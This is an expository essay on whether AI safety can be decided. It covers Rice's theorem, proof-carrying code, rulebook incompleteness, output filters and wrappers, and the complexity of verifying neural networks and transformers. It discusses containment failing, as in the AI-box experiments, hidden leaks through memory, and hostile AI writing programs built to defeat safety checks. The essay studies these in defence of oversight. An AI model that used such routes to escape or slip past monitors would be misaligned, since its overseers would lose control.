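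Fox develops this objection formally and uses it to dispute the conclusions of Alfonseca and colleagues. He calls any set of Turing machines a trait, and a machine has the trait if it belongs to the set. A trait is semantic if, whenever a machine has it, every machine that computes the same function has it too. Otherwise, it is syntactic. Squaring the input is a semantic trait, and having twelve states is a syntactic one. Fox's main results are:

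- Every semantic trait that some machines have and others lack is undecidable. This is Rice's theorem applied to machines.
- Some syntactic traits are undecidable too.
- If some machine has a trait, and every machine with the trait must keep within a computable limit on time or memory, the trait is syntactic. This is because we can add pointless work to any program until it breaks the limit, without changing the function it computes.
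- A trait is undecidable if it consists of a non-empty semantic trait plus a finite number of machines, at least one, that make it syntactic. An example is the set of all squaring programs plus one particular program that cubes its input.

Fox's proof that some syntactic traits are undecidable has a gap. He uses the trait of having exactly n states and halting on every input, and wrongly assumes that if there is an algorithm to decide this trait for each n, there is a single algorithm for all n. With a fixed alphabet, there are only finitely many essentially different machines with n states, so a table of answers would be enough to decide the trait for each n.

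The result is still true, and a different example proves it: the trait of having an even number of states and halting on every input. If an algorithm could detect this trait, we could use it to tell whether any given machine halts on every input, first adding an unused state if the machine has an odd number of them. Rice's theorem makes such a test impossible.

Fox then argues that many traits people want in AI are probably syntactic. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less likely to call it intelligent. A self-driving bus about to carry twenty children off a cliff has to choose within a second, so a machine that deliberates too long can hardly count as moral. Fox conjectures that intelligence, superintelligence and morality all require a machine to act within some time limit. If so, Rice's theorem cannot show that these traits are undecidable, and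 he thinks they may be decidable.

Fox suspects that containment is syntactic as well, but for a different reason. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Anyone watching the tape would learn the secret, even though the machine computes the same function as one that never wrote it down.

He still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and talked human gatekeepers into releasing him in three of five attempts. The experiments are evidence that containment can fail, but they are not evidence that no algorithm can determine which machines are contained.

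### Why the harming proof survives

Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle these questions. His objection succeeds against Alfonseca and colleagues' later claim that people may be unable to recognise superintelligence, which is the only place they use the theorem. But they use a direct reduction from the halting problem, not Rice's theorem, to prove that the harming problem is undecidable. This proof needs only a program that does harm if and only if T halts, so it works whether harmlessness is semantic or syntactic. Fox mentions the reduction in his introduction but analyses only Rice's theorem.

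The reduction also holds when we include the environment, as long as we keep it fixed. Suppose a computer controls the floodgate, and HarmHumans is the command that opens it. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program that might run on this computer, whether the program will open the gate.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that running T harms nobody, and Fox's example of the secret on the tape shows how that assumption can fail. If someone can read the computer's memory, T might write a dangerous secret there and then run forever, so HaltHarm would do harm even though T never halts. The proof therefore holds only if running T is harmless, for example because nobody can read the computer's memory.

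Time limits do not make the desired traits decidable either. Suppose some system A is intelligent, harmless and quick enough. Take any Turing machine T that starts on a blank tape, and build a modified version of A, called B. Given an input of length n, B first runs T for n steps. If T has halted by then, B does something harmful. Otherwise, B behaves as A would.

If T never halts, the modified system always gives the same answers as A, only slightly later. If T halts, the modified system does harm on every input that is long enough. An algorithm that could recognise every system with the desired traits could therefore be used to solve the halting problem. This argument assumes that the time limit allows for the extra steps and that running T does not deprive the system of one of the traits. If we accept those assumptions, the argument answers the question Fox leaves open.

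We can avoid this result by choosing a trait that depends on how a program is written. For example, suppose the computer at the dam can run only the code it starts with, and only one type of instruction can send a signal to the floodgate. A sound verifier can then approve exactly the programs that contain no such instruction. It works like the verifier that looks for instructions to print 0.

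## Systems designed so that their safety can be proved

The verifier at the dam works because the programmers write their programs in a form that makes safety easy to check. An inspector who must judge every program that arrives cannot rely on this, but AI developers can choose what they build. Several researchers have therefore proposed building only systems whose design comes with a proof of safety.

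### Building from parts with known properties

Melo, Máximo and colleagues made this proposal in a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and published an expanded version in *Scientific Reports* in May 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that people have already expressed what they want as a program, called a judge, that always decides whether the system's output for a given input is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

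No algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether it is aligned. The proof, like the one for harm, reduces the halting problem to this question. It uses a system that runs a Turing machine T first and is otherwise aligned, so the system gives the judge something to accept only if T halts.

The proof is about arbitrary systems, so Melo and colleagues do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible. They suggest starting with a finite list of parts proved to be aligned and a finite list of ways to combine parts that preserve alignment. Anything assembled this way is also aligned, and the record of its assembly serves as proof that it is aligned. There are infinitely many such systems, and a program could list them one after another.

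One example is a neural network with a finite number of layers. Each layer carries out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so we can know that each layer, and therefore the whole network, always finishes without having to solve the halting problem.

But the example is about halting, and halting carries over from the parts to the whole much more easily than harmlessness does. Suppose one part of a medical system doubles a dose, and doubling any standard dose is safe. Two such parts in a row quadruple the dose, which could kill the patient. To prove that the whole system is safe, the builders would have to state what inputs each part needs and what outputs it will then produce, and show that these conditions still hold when the parts are connected. Apart from a filter on outputs, Melo and colleagues do not describe any parts or ways of combining them that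 would preserve alignment in a general AI system.

### Why it is not enough that a system always halts

Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to have a built-in guarantee that it will halt, because the judge can only assess an output once the system has produced it. They claim that this guarantee would make alignment and other properties decidable, although checking them might take too long in practice.

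The fast answering system shows what is wrong with this claim. It answers yes to question n if T halts within n steps and otherwise answers no. It always halts, so anyone can check its answer to any particular question. But if the judge rejects the answer yes, the system is aligned if and only if it answers no to all of the infinitely many questions, which means that T never halts. No algorithm can decide that for every T. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses nearly the same example to show that guaranteed halting does not remove the undecidability.

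The claim is true if inputs have a fixed length, as Melo and colleagues assume in their worked example. A system whose inputs are L bits long has 2^L possible inputs, and the judge can check the output for each one. For inputs of 1,000 bits, there are about 10^301 outputs to check.

A single time limit for every input also helps, because a program that must stop within N steps can read at most N symbols, which leaves only finitely many cases to run. The answering system has no such limit, because it runs for longer as n increases. One of the mechanisms that Melo and colleagues propose, a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps, would therefore work in principle.

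One proposal is to limit the system to around 2^80 steps and about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to analyse each one. At a billion steps per second, a single run of 2^80 steps would take about 38 million years, so people could check such a system by running it only if the step limit were much lower.

Melo and colleagues also propose giving the system a goal that discourages it from running for too long. Its score would be the reward for the state it reaches minus a penalty that grows with time and eventually exceeds any possible reward. They say that this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system tries to maximise that score. They can't assume this, because whether a system pursues the goal its developers specified is the question they set out to answer. An external counter that cuts off the power does not depend on what the system is trying to do.

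Melo and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect guarantee that a system will halt would not make it safe. A program that opens a floodgate and then stops would satisfy that guarantee.

### Making the builder supply the proof

Melo and colleagues see their work as supporting an earlier proposal that does not require an algorithm that decides whether a system is safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose building powerful AI systems from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. Every program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. The computer runs the program only after checking that the proof is valid.

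They would extend this to other machines, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, which would act only after checking a proof that the action complied with the rules. An AI system could write both the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would still be responsible for the specification, with help from AI.

Checking a proof is decidable because a formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each must be an axiom or follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a checker can go through the list and stop at the end. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof language that is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

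A program could search for a proof that a given system is safe by generating every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one is such a proof. The search will eventually find a proof if one exists and will never end otherwise, but no algorithm can tell in every case which of these will happen.

Suppose a builder submits HaltHarm, the program that harms people if and only if T halts on input I. The builder has to prove that T never halts on I, so the computer never has to decide whether T halts. If T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, nobody can currently supply that proof, so the computer will not run the program even though it may be harmless.

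The main practical difficulty is that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will make the search manageable, partly by dividing it into smaller tasks. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, but if a 100-bit proof splits into two independent 50-bit halves, there are only 2^51 candidates to try, about 560 trillion times fewer.

I think the best feature of this proposal is that nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Even a hostile superintelligence could not get a correct checker to accept an invalid proof. It might still exploit a mistake in the specification, or a difference between the real machine and the proof's mathematical description of it.

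Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the only way to guarantee safety. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a system must have a flaw if no proof of its safety exists, and that a powerful AI might find it.

Every true claim about what a closed computer of known size will never do has a proof, because a complete list of the computer's possible runs would be one. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to write down, so the lack of a usable proof is weak evidence of a flaw. For programs with unlimited memory, the argument that a missing proof indicates a flaw fails completely. Whatever true axioms we choose, as long as a program can list them, some programs will run forever even though the axioms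 can't prove that they will. Nobody can use the missing proof to make such a program halt.

By late 2026, researchers had made progress in proving safety for parts of programs and in narrow domains, but nobody had proved a general AI system safe. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on quantitative safety guarantees in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. They were part of a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Daigle (2026) reported in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that the US defence research agency DARPA had launched a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning.

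In a four-week project, Google DeepMind used the AI system AlphaProof Code to verify parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the system found no new vulnerabilities in those parts and identified known faults in older versions. People still provided input and reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the project.

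This suggests that AI may reduce the effort that proofs require, which was one of the main obstacles for seL4. But even some supporters doubt that complete guarantees of reliability will arrive in time. One is David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, who considered it more realistic to work on controlling and mitigating the harms, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

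### No finite rulebook certifies every safe program

Proof-carrying code excludes safe programs that come without a proof. Pérez-Acle showed in November 2026 that no rules of proof are good enough to give every safe program a proof.

He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper uses a rulebook, which is a finite text with a checking procedure that always finishes. The rulebook certifies a program if some finite certificate, of any length, passes the check. Like a sound verifier, a sound rulebook never certifies a program that breaks the rules.

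The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The programs are in a universal language, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rules concern what a program visibly does, and not how its code is written.
- Every approval depends on a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

Take the rule that a program must never open a certain safe. The proof constructs a harmless program that a given sound rulebook fails to certify:

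1. Write a program q that tries every possible certificate in turn and checks whether it certifies q itself. If q ever finds one that does, it opens the safe. A standard theorem by Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
2. Suppose the rulebook certifies q. Then q will eventually find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook has certified an unsafe program.
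3. The rulebook is sound, so this cannot happen. There is no certificate for q, and q will search forever without opening the safe.
4. So q is safe, but the rulebook does not certify it.

No sound verifier can certify every program that never prints 0. Pérez-Acle adds that one safe program the rulebook misses, q, is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's checking procedure. He built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each time q was fewer than 950 characters longer than the checker. Every sound rulebook also misses infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, we could complete it by adding a list of them.

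Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can follow the proof above and conclude that q is safe. They can then add q to the rulebook, but the larger rulebook will leave out another program.

Some rules are even harder to certify, such as the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. A program that has answered a million requests may ignore the next one, and a request that has gone unanswered for a year may get an answer tomorrow. Pérez-Acle proves that no sound rulebook can certify all the programs that obey this rule or all the programs that break it. By contrast, anyone who sees a program open the safe knows at once that it has broken the rule against opening it.

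He also proves which rules about visible behaviour a rulebook can certify completely. A finite record must be enough to establish compliance, later behaviour must not be able to undo it, and a program must be able to list the records that establish it. "Ask for permission before doing anything else" meets these conditions because the program's first visible action determines whether it complies. A rule that forbids something forever cannot be certified completely unless every program obeys it.

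To find out how often hard cases arise by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. Of those he could classify, only 1.6% were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. People do not write programs at random, so we can infer little about ordinary software from this result. But it does suggest that the danger comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the check, which is worrying if the programmer may be a hostile AI.

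A safety verifier can be useful even if it rejects some safe programs. The Linux operating system, for example, has a verifier for small programs that extend its kernel, and it admits only those it can prove safe. A verifier needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list can omit other safe programs, as long as people can get what they want from the ones it includes.

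### Blocking harm without predicting it

If we can recognise harmful outputs one at a time, we can get the behaviour of any safe program from a program that is easy to certify. Suppose we have a recogniser, a program that always finishes and correctly tells us whether a given output is harmful. Take any program p and put it inside a wrapper that does the following:

- It runs p, but holds back each output before it can have any effect.
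- It applies the recogniser to the output.
- If the output is harmless, it releases it. Otherwise, it releases a fixed harmless message instead and stops p.

The wrapped program never releases a harmful output, because everything it releases is either the fixed message or something the recogniser has approved. The same proof works for every input and every p. A gatekeeper only has to check that the wrapper is in place and that p cannot bypass it.

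If p is safe, the recogniser never flags it, so the wrapped program gives the same outputs as p, slightly later. The rulebook theorem therefore limits which code people can certify, but not which safe behaviours they can have. If a rulebook leaves out a safe program, it can still certify a wrapped version that does the same things. Pérez-Acle treats wrapping as changing how a program runs rather than judging the original program, so it does not contradict his theorem.

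Suppose we wrap HaltHarm. If T halts, the wrapper blocks the call to HarmHumans. We may never know whether T halts, and so whether the wrapper will ever have to intervene, but we know that the wrapped program is safe in either case. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues does not cover this kind of controller.

Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter, in which the judge replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one. They say it works for any system that is guaranteed to halt, a condition they need because they want an acceptable output for every input. If the goal is only to prevent harmful outputs, the system doesn't need to halt, because a program that runs forever without producing an output has no output for the filter to block.

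Interrupting a program can enforce only rules that the program breaks by taking a particular action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a gate that must allow or block each action of an AI agent before it takes effect, and must never interfere with an agent that is following the rules. If the gate has reliable answers to the questions its decisions depend on, it can enforce a rule exactly when every violation becomes certain after a finite number of actions and an algorithm can tell which histories are still permitted.

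A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets these conditions, because the gate can keep a running total and block any payment that would exceed the limit. But the gate cannot enforce a rule that the agent must eventually confirm every payment, because it would have to predict, before each payment, whether the agent will later confirm it. The gate cannot reverse a payment once it has allowed it, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have obeyed the rule.

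### What the recogniser has to know

The wrapper replaces the problem of predicting programs with that of recognising harm. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a system can produce any text, a filter exists that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

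Some kinds of harm are easy to recognise. If the only danger is a signal that opens the floodgate, the wrapper can block that signal, even though no algorithm can tell from the code of every program whether the program will send it. As Amer and colleagues point out, this works only if the wrapper sees every action and can stop it in time.

Recognising harm is much harder if the output is a program that someone else will run. Writing the file looks harmless, but the program may do harm when it runs. To judge it in advance, the recogniser would have to decide whether an arbitrary program will do harm, which is the undecidable problem that the wrapper was meant to avoid. A second wrapper, on the recipient's computer, could instead block the harmful action when the program attempts it. This works as long as every harmful action has to pass through a computer that people control.

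The output may also be advice to a person. Amer and colleagues prove that recognising harmful messages is undecidable for an imaginary recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They stress that this is not a theorem about persuading real people. Nobody knows how to write a program that can reliably predict whether medical or political advice will hurt a real person a year later, and a solution to the halting problem would not give us one.

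Limiting the length of outputs removes the undecidability, because there are then only finitely many possible outputs and a table that correctly marks each one as harmful or harmless exists. This does little to help, because somebody would still have to know which outputs are harmful to fill in the table.

People could use a recogniser that blocks everything it is unsure about. The wrapped program would still be provably safe, but it would no longer do everything the original safe program did. Such caution can also be dangerous because, as Amer and colleagues note, a filter might withhold a warning or remedy that people need.

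The wrapper also needs a harmless alternative to whatever it blocks. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall will crash even if it brakes. A wrapper for the car would have to intervene while the car could still stop safely, which requires predicting how the car will move but not what the driving program will output. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every input has at least one acceptable output.

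Proof-carrying code also depends on a definition of harm, because a proof can only establish what its specification states. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and they recommend starting with such problems. They do not offer a formal specification of "don't drive humanity extinct".

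## Neural networks and language models: studying what is likely to be built

Systems that come with a safety proof help only if developers agree to build them, and nobody yet knows how to build a general AI with such a proof. Another way to narrow the question is to forecast which systems people will build and study only those, whether or not their design makes proofs easy. The obvious candidates are neural networks, particularly transformers, which underlie most modern language models.

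### The case for studying likely systems

The term "prosaic AI", coined in 2016, refers to a general AI that people could build with roughly the methods they already have, without any new insight into how intelligence works. There is a case for studying such systems now if there is a reasonable chance that people will build them, because researchers already know roughly what they would have to make safe. Researchers may not know how large the networks will be or exactly how developers will train them, but these details matter little until someone has a method that works for any version. An AI that contains some new idea will probably still use many existing techniques and share their problems.

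It is also very hard to show that nobody can align such a system, because that means ruling out every method people might ever think of. Work on a specific kind of system should either produce a method or help explain why there isn't one. A convincing explanation would be valuable too, because people would know before building the system that they could not fix the problem afterward, and that they would have to rely on agreements with each other to avoid a catastrophe.

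A developer who builds only from verified parts accepts limits on what the system can do in return for a proof. Researchers who study likely systems instead start from the design they expect developers to choose, and may be able to prove little about it. Their forecast could also be wrong, or a system could rewrite itself into a kind they didn't study.

The halting problem can remain even when we consider a smaller class of systems. HaltHarm is a single program, yet no algorithm can decide which of its inputs lead to harm. So we have to check whether the problem arises for each likely architecture. For language models, that depends mainly on how much text the system can read, write and store.

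### Networks that always finish

The simplest case is a feed-forward network, which consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves any other total unchanged. Data passes through the layers once, so every run finishes after the same number of steps.

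Suppose such a network reads a photograph of a stop sign and returns a score for "speed limit", and we want to know whether any small change to the pixels can push that score above some threshold. If a pixel can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many altered photographs, so we cannot try them all. An algorithm can still answer the question exactly. Each ReLU unit either passes on its total or returns zero. Once we fix which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard method called linear programming finds the highest score that the formula can reach. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2^n such patterns, so the algorithm finishes after checking them all. The limit is 1,024 patterns for 10 units and about 10^90 for 300.

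Probably no exact method is always fast. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can any allowed photograph push the score above the threshold?" is such a problem, because a photograph that does so is the proof. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

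A small construction shows why networks are this hard to verify. Take a logic puzzle with variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Deciding whether some choice of values meets all the conditions is a well-known NP-complete problem. We can turn any such puzzle into a network:

1. Represent true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not z" becomes 1 − z.
2. For each condition, add up its three values and compute 1 − max(0, 1 − total). The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is.
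3. If there are m conditions, add up their results, subtract m − 1, and replace a negative number with zero. The output is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise.

ReLU units can do all of this. Some input makes the network output 1 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also solve the puzzle quickly. If the inputs may be fractions, a few extra units can lower the output whenever a value is not 0 or 1.

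NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as networks grow, and a network trained to read road signs may be far easier to check than one that encodes a logic puzzle. Many verifiers therefore begin with a quick method that is sound but not complete. Layer by layer, they compute a range that must contain each unit's value. If the range for the final score stays below the threshold, no allowed input can produce a score above it.

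If the computed range does not stay below the threshold, the network's actual output still may. Suppose two units both compute x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but the ranges alone only place it between −1 and 1, because they leave out the fact that the two units are always equal. Splitting the range of x into ten parts and checking each separately narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. Splitting works well for one input, but halving the range of every pixel in a small 28-by-28 image produces about 10^236 pieces, so a practical verifier has to choose carefully where to split.

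Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) write in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that tools for verifying feed-forward networks have improved substantially over the past decade, and that researchers compare them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. They add that transformers "remain largely out of reach". This may be partly because the properties people want to verify are harder to define. A few inequalities can express the requirement that small changes to a photograph must not change its label, but nobody can write down in that way what it means for a chatbot's answer to be harmless.

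### One pass over a limited text

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Each such calculation, called a single pass, always finishes, as a run of a feed-forward network does.

If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 positions, there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible texts. With 4,096 positions, there are about 10^19,247. Because these numbers are finite, any question about what the model does in one pass over such a text is decidable in principle, though running the model on every text would take far too long.

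In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how hard such questions are for transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return a verdict, as a spam filter might. They asked whether an algorithm can decide, for any given encoder, whether it accepts at least one text. Many safety questions contain this one. For example, to check that a filter never accepts a message that breaks some rule, we can ask whether any message both breaks the rule and gets accepted.

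They proved that the question is always decidable if the text can have at most n tokens. If we write n as a row of n strokes, the problem is NP-complete for sufficiently expressive encoders. The offending text is again a proof that we can check by running the encoder once. If we write n in binary, the problem becomes much harder relative to the length of its description, because ten binary digits can specify a limit of 1,000 tokens and twenty can specify a limit of a million.

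### Texts of any length

If the text has no length limit, the answer depends on the transformer's design and how precisely it calculates. Each layer of a transformer uses attention to update every position in the text with information from other positions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, while hard attention uses only the positions with the highest score. Most transformers also receive positional information, which specifies where each token is in the text.

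Sälzer and colleagues, Bergsträßer and colleagues, and *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) cover different combinations of these features. The table lists their results on whether an algorithm can decide, for every transformer of the stated kind, if it accepts at least one text.

| Kind of transformer | Decidable? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, rich positional information, unlimited precision | No | Sälzer and colleagues |
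| The same, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the text's length | No | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Softmax attention or averaging hard attention, no positional information, finite but unlimited precision | No | *The Counting Power of Transformers*, as Bergsträßer and colleagues report it |
| Fixed number of bits for every number | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Hard attention to exactly one position at a time | Yes, but EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

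NEXPTIME is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Here, "exponential" means exponential in the size of the transformer's description.

The proof for unlimited precision uses the problem of filling a staircase with square tiles, one in the first row, two in the second and so on, so that neighbouring tiles match. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles and matching rules whether this is possible, because the rows can record the successive steps of a Turing machine. If we write out the rows one after another as a text, a transformer can check whether the tiling is correct, so it accepts some text if and only if a correct tiling exists. The transformer needs the starting position of each row to compare a tile with its neighbour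 in the previous row. Its positional information includes these positions, which are the running totals 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on.

With a fixed number of bits, this stops working for long texts because the positional information must eventually repeat. For example, 16 bits can represent at most 65,536 different values. Sälzer and colleagues compare the effect to a limit on the length of the text. Real networks run on hardware that uses a fixed number of bits, so the halting problem does not prevent the analysis of one pass of an actual transformer, however long the text.

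The remaining obstacle is the time it would take. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that quite small transformers can recognise texts of enormous length. In their illustration, the symbols of a text are numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, and the transformer looks back from each number to check that it is one more than the previous number. With N binary digits instead of four, the text can describe a row of 2^N squares, such as the tape of a Turing machine. When the counter reaches the end, it starts again, and the next row describes the tape one step later. To check that step, the transformer looks back to the last place where the counter had the same value.

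A machine with 2^n squares of tape can run for around 2^(2^n) steps before it has to stop or repeat itself. So Bergsträßer and colleagues could construct, for every n, a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10^308 symbols. Someone who tested this transformer on every text that would fit in the observable universe would never see it accept one. They add that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one text takes at least doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

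This is a much less serious problem for safety than it looks, because nobody can send a message of 10^308 symbols. If we consider only messages short enough for people to send, the question is back in NP, where the only difficulty is the number of texts to consider, which is at least 10^4,699.

It is also unclear whether training ever produces transformers of this kind. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact representations. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot contain large counters, which might be easier to verify. A forecast of what people will build could help most here, because the hardness proofs cover transformers that researchers construct by hand. If training reliably produces simpler transformers, which nobody has shown, the worst cases may hardly matter.

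Sälzer and colleagues point out that existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete, so the hardness results do not directly apply to them. Because such a method may answer "unknown", it can be fast, as termination provers are for ordinary programs. Sälzer and colleagues also note that many methods for interpreting what a network does are not even sound, so a favourable result from them is evidence but not proof.

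### From single passes to a universal machine

A language model writes one token at a time, reading the text so far to choose each one. If it always chooses the most probable token and can read only the last 1,000, those 1,000 tokens determine the next one, so the model is a finite machine that must eventually stop or repeat itself. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that adding a simple external memory removes this limit.

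He used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and did not retrain it. He connected the model to a memory that can store any number of named pieces of text, and ran the two in a loop:

1. A short program fetches the next prompt from memory and fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to.
2. The model completes the prompt.
3. The program looks in the model's answer for new values and writes them to memory. One of these values determines which prompt comes next.
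4. The loop repeats until the next prompt is the word "halt".

The program outside the model only finds and replaces patterns, which a finite machine can do, so the program and the model are both limited on their own.

Schuurmans then wrote prompts that make the system imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt, which specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. He tested the model on all 29, with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and it gave the right answer each time. A run of any length is correct if the model gets each step right.

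Not every model he considered could do this. He could not get the one he used to follow "if, then, else" instructions reliably, so he rewrote everything using only "if, then". He called the model's behaviour brittle and expected better models to have less trouble.

He proves that the whole system is universal by showing that the model is predictable on 29 prompts. Within the loop, the network of 540 billion parameters acts as a table with 29 entries. The undecidability comes entirely from the memory. No algorithm can tell, for every starting content of the memory, whether the loop will ever reach "halt". If reaching it set off a harmful action, the system would be another HaltHarm, and a complete understanding of the network would not help anyone decide which starting contents lead to harm. A monitor that waits for the word "halt" could still block the action.

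*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removes the need for the external memory by changing how the model writes. Normally a model continues a text from its end. Here it reads a few tokens at the beginning of a long text, adds its answer to the end, and moves forward by one token. The text in between works as a queue that can hold any amount of data. The paper proves that such a system with 2,027 rules can imitate the same 15-state machine, and presents a single prompt under which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly.

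The model must sometimes write two tokens in one step. If it always wrote one, the queue would never get longer, and the system could use only as much memory as its input takes up. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that this way of writing may look peculiar, because models are trained to predict the token that comes directly after the ones they have read. Their result shows what a model can do inside an unusual procedure that is not part of ordinary chatbot use.

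Other proofs concern transformers in general. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they are allowed to write any number of intermediate steps before they answer. Schuurmans notes that proofs of this type choose the network's weights specifically for the simulation and typically require very precise numbers, so they do not apply directly to existing models.

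An AI agent that saves notes to files and reads them later runs in a loop much like the one Schuurmans built. No real system has unlimited memory, but this agent's memory is limited by the size of the disk, not by the number of tokens it can read at once. For most purposes, such an agent is universal in the same sense as a laptop. CSER's suggestion that a capable AI need not run arbitrary programs therefore looks less promising for this architecture, since people already want agents that write and run code.

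Großmann summarises a 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal that divides architectures in the same way. Deciding whether a system meets a non-trivial alignment requirement on all its inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Großmann cites this to support his claim that alignment "is not solvable", but acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that particular restricted systems may be easy to verify. This concession considerably weakens his claim, because a question can be undecidable for an architecture and still have a provable answer for a particular system, as seL4 shows.

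### Which texts a model can produce

For a filter that checks a model's output, the range of texts the model can produce matters most, and this depends surprisingly little on what the model can compute. In their theorem about exact filters, Amer and colleagues assume that the model can produce every finite text, but they stress that universality, the ability to run any program, does not establish this. A universal system might still print only "yes" or "no", which would leave the filter just two outputs to check.

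A very simple model, on the other hand, can produce any text without being universal, if it chooses each token at random, always gives every token at least a tiny probability, and has no length limit. If no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, no filter for this model can be exact, even though the model itself can compute nothing of interest.

According to Amer and colleagues, the impossibility holds even if the model cannot produce every text, as long as it can produce all the texts needed for one reduction from the halting problem. These could be, for example, programs that each run some Turing machine and then do something harmful. A model that writes code on request, with no limit on length, could plausibly produce all of them.

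Deployed models have a limit on output length, so an exact filter exists in principle for each of them. But Amer and colleagues prove that, if the policy is undecidable without the limit, no algorithm can construct the right filter for every limit. Developers may therefore need new ideas, not just more computing time, each time they allow longer outputs. An exact filter may also be too slow to use. Amer and colleagues cite work by Sarah Ball and others showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter need not exist even where an exact one does.

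Developers often use a second language model as the filter. The theorem holds however the filter works, so a more intelligent filter faces the same limit. If the policy is undecidable and the model can produce every text, even a filter that makes random choices will be wrong at least half the time about some particular text.

### What people can learn by testing

People can run a system that is likely to be built, or an early version of it, and see what it does. Suppose testers draw 3,000 tasks at random from those that users will give the system, and find no harmful output. If the true rate of harm were one in a thousand or more, the chance of finding none would be at most about 5%. This reasoning works even if the system is universal and nobody understands how it reaches its answers.

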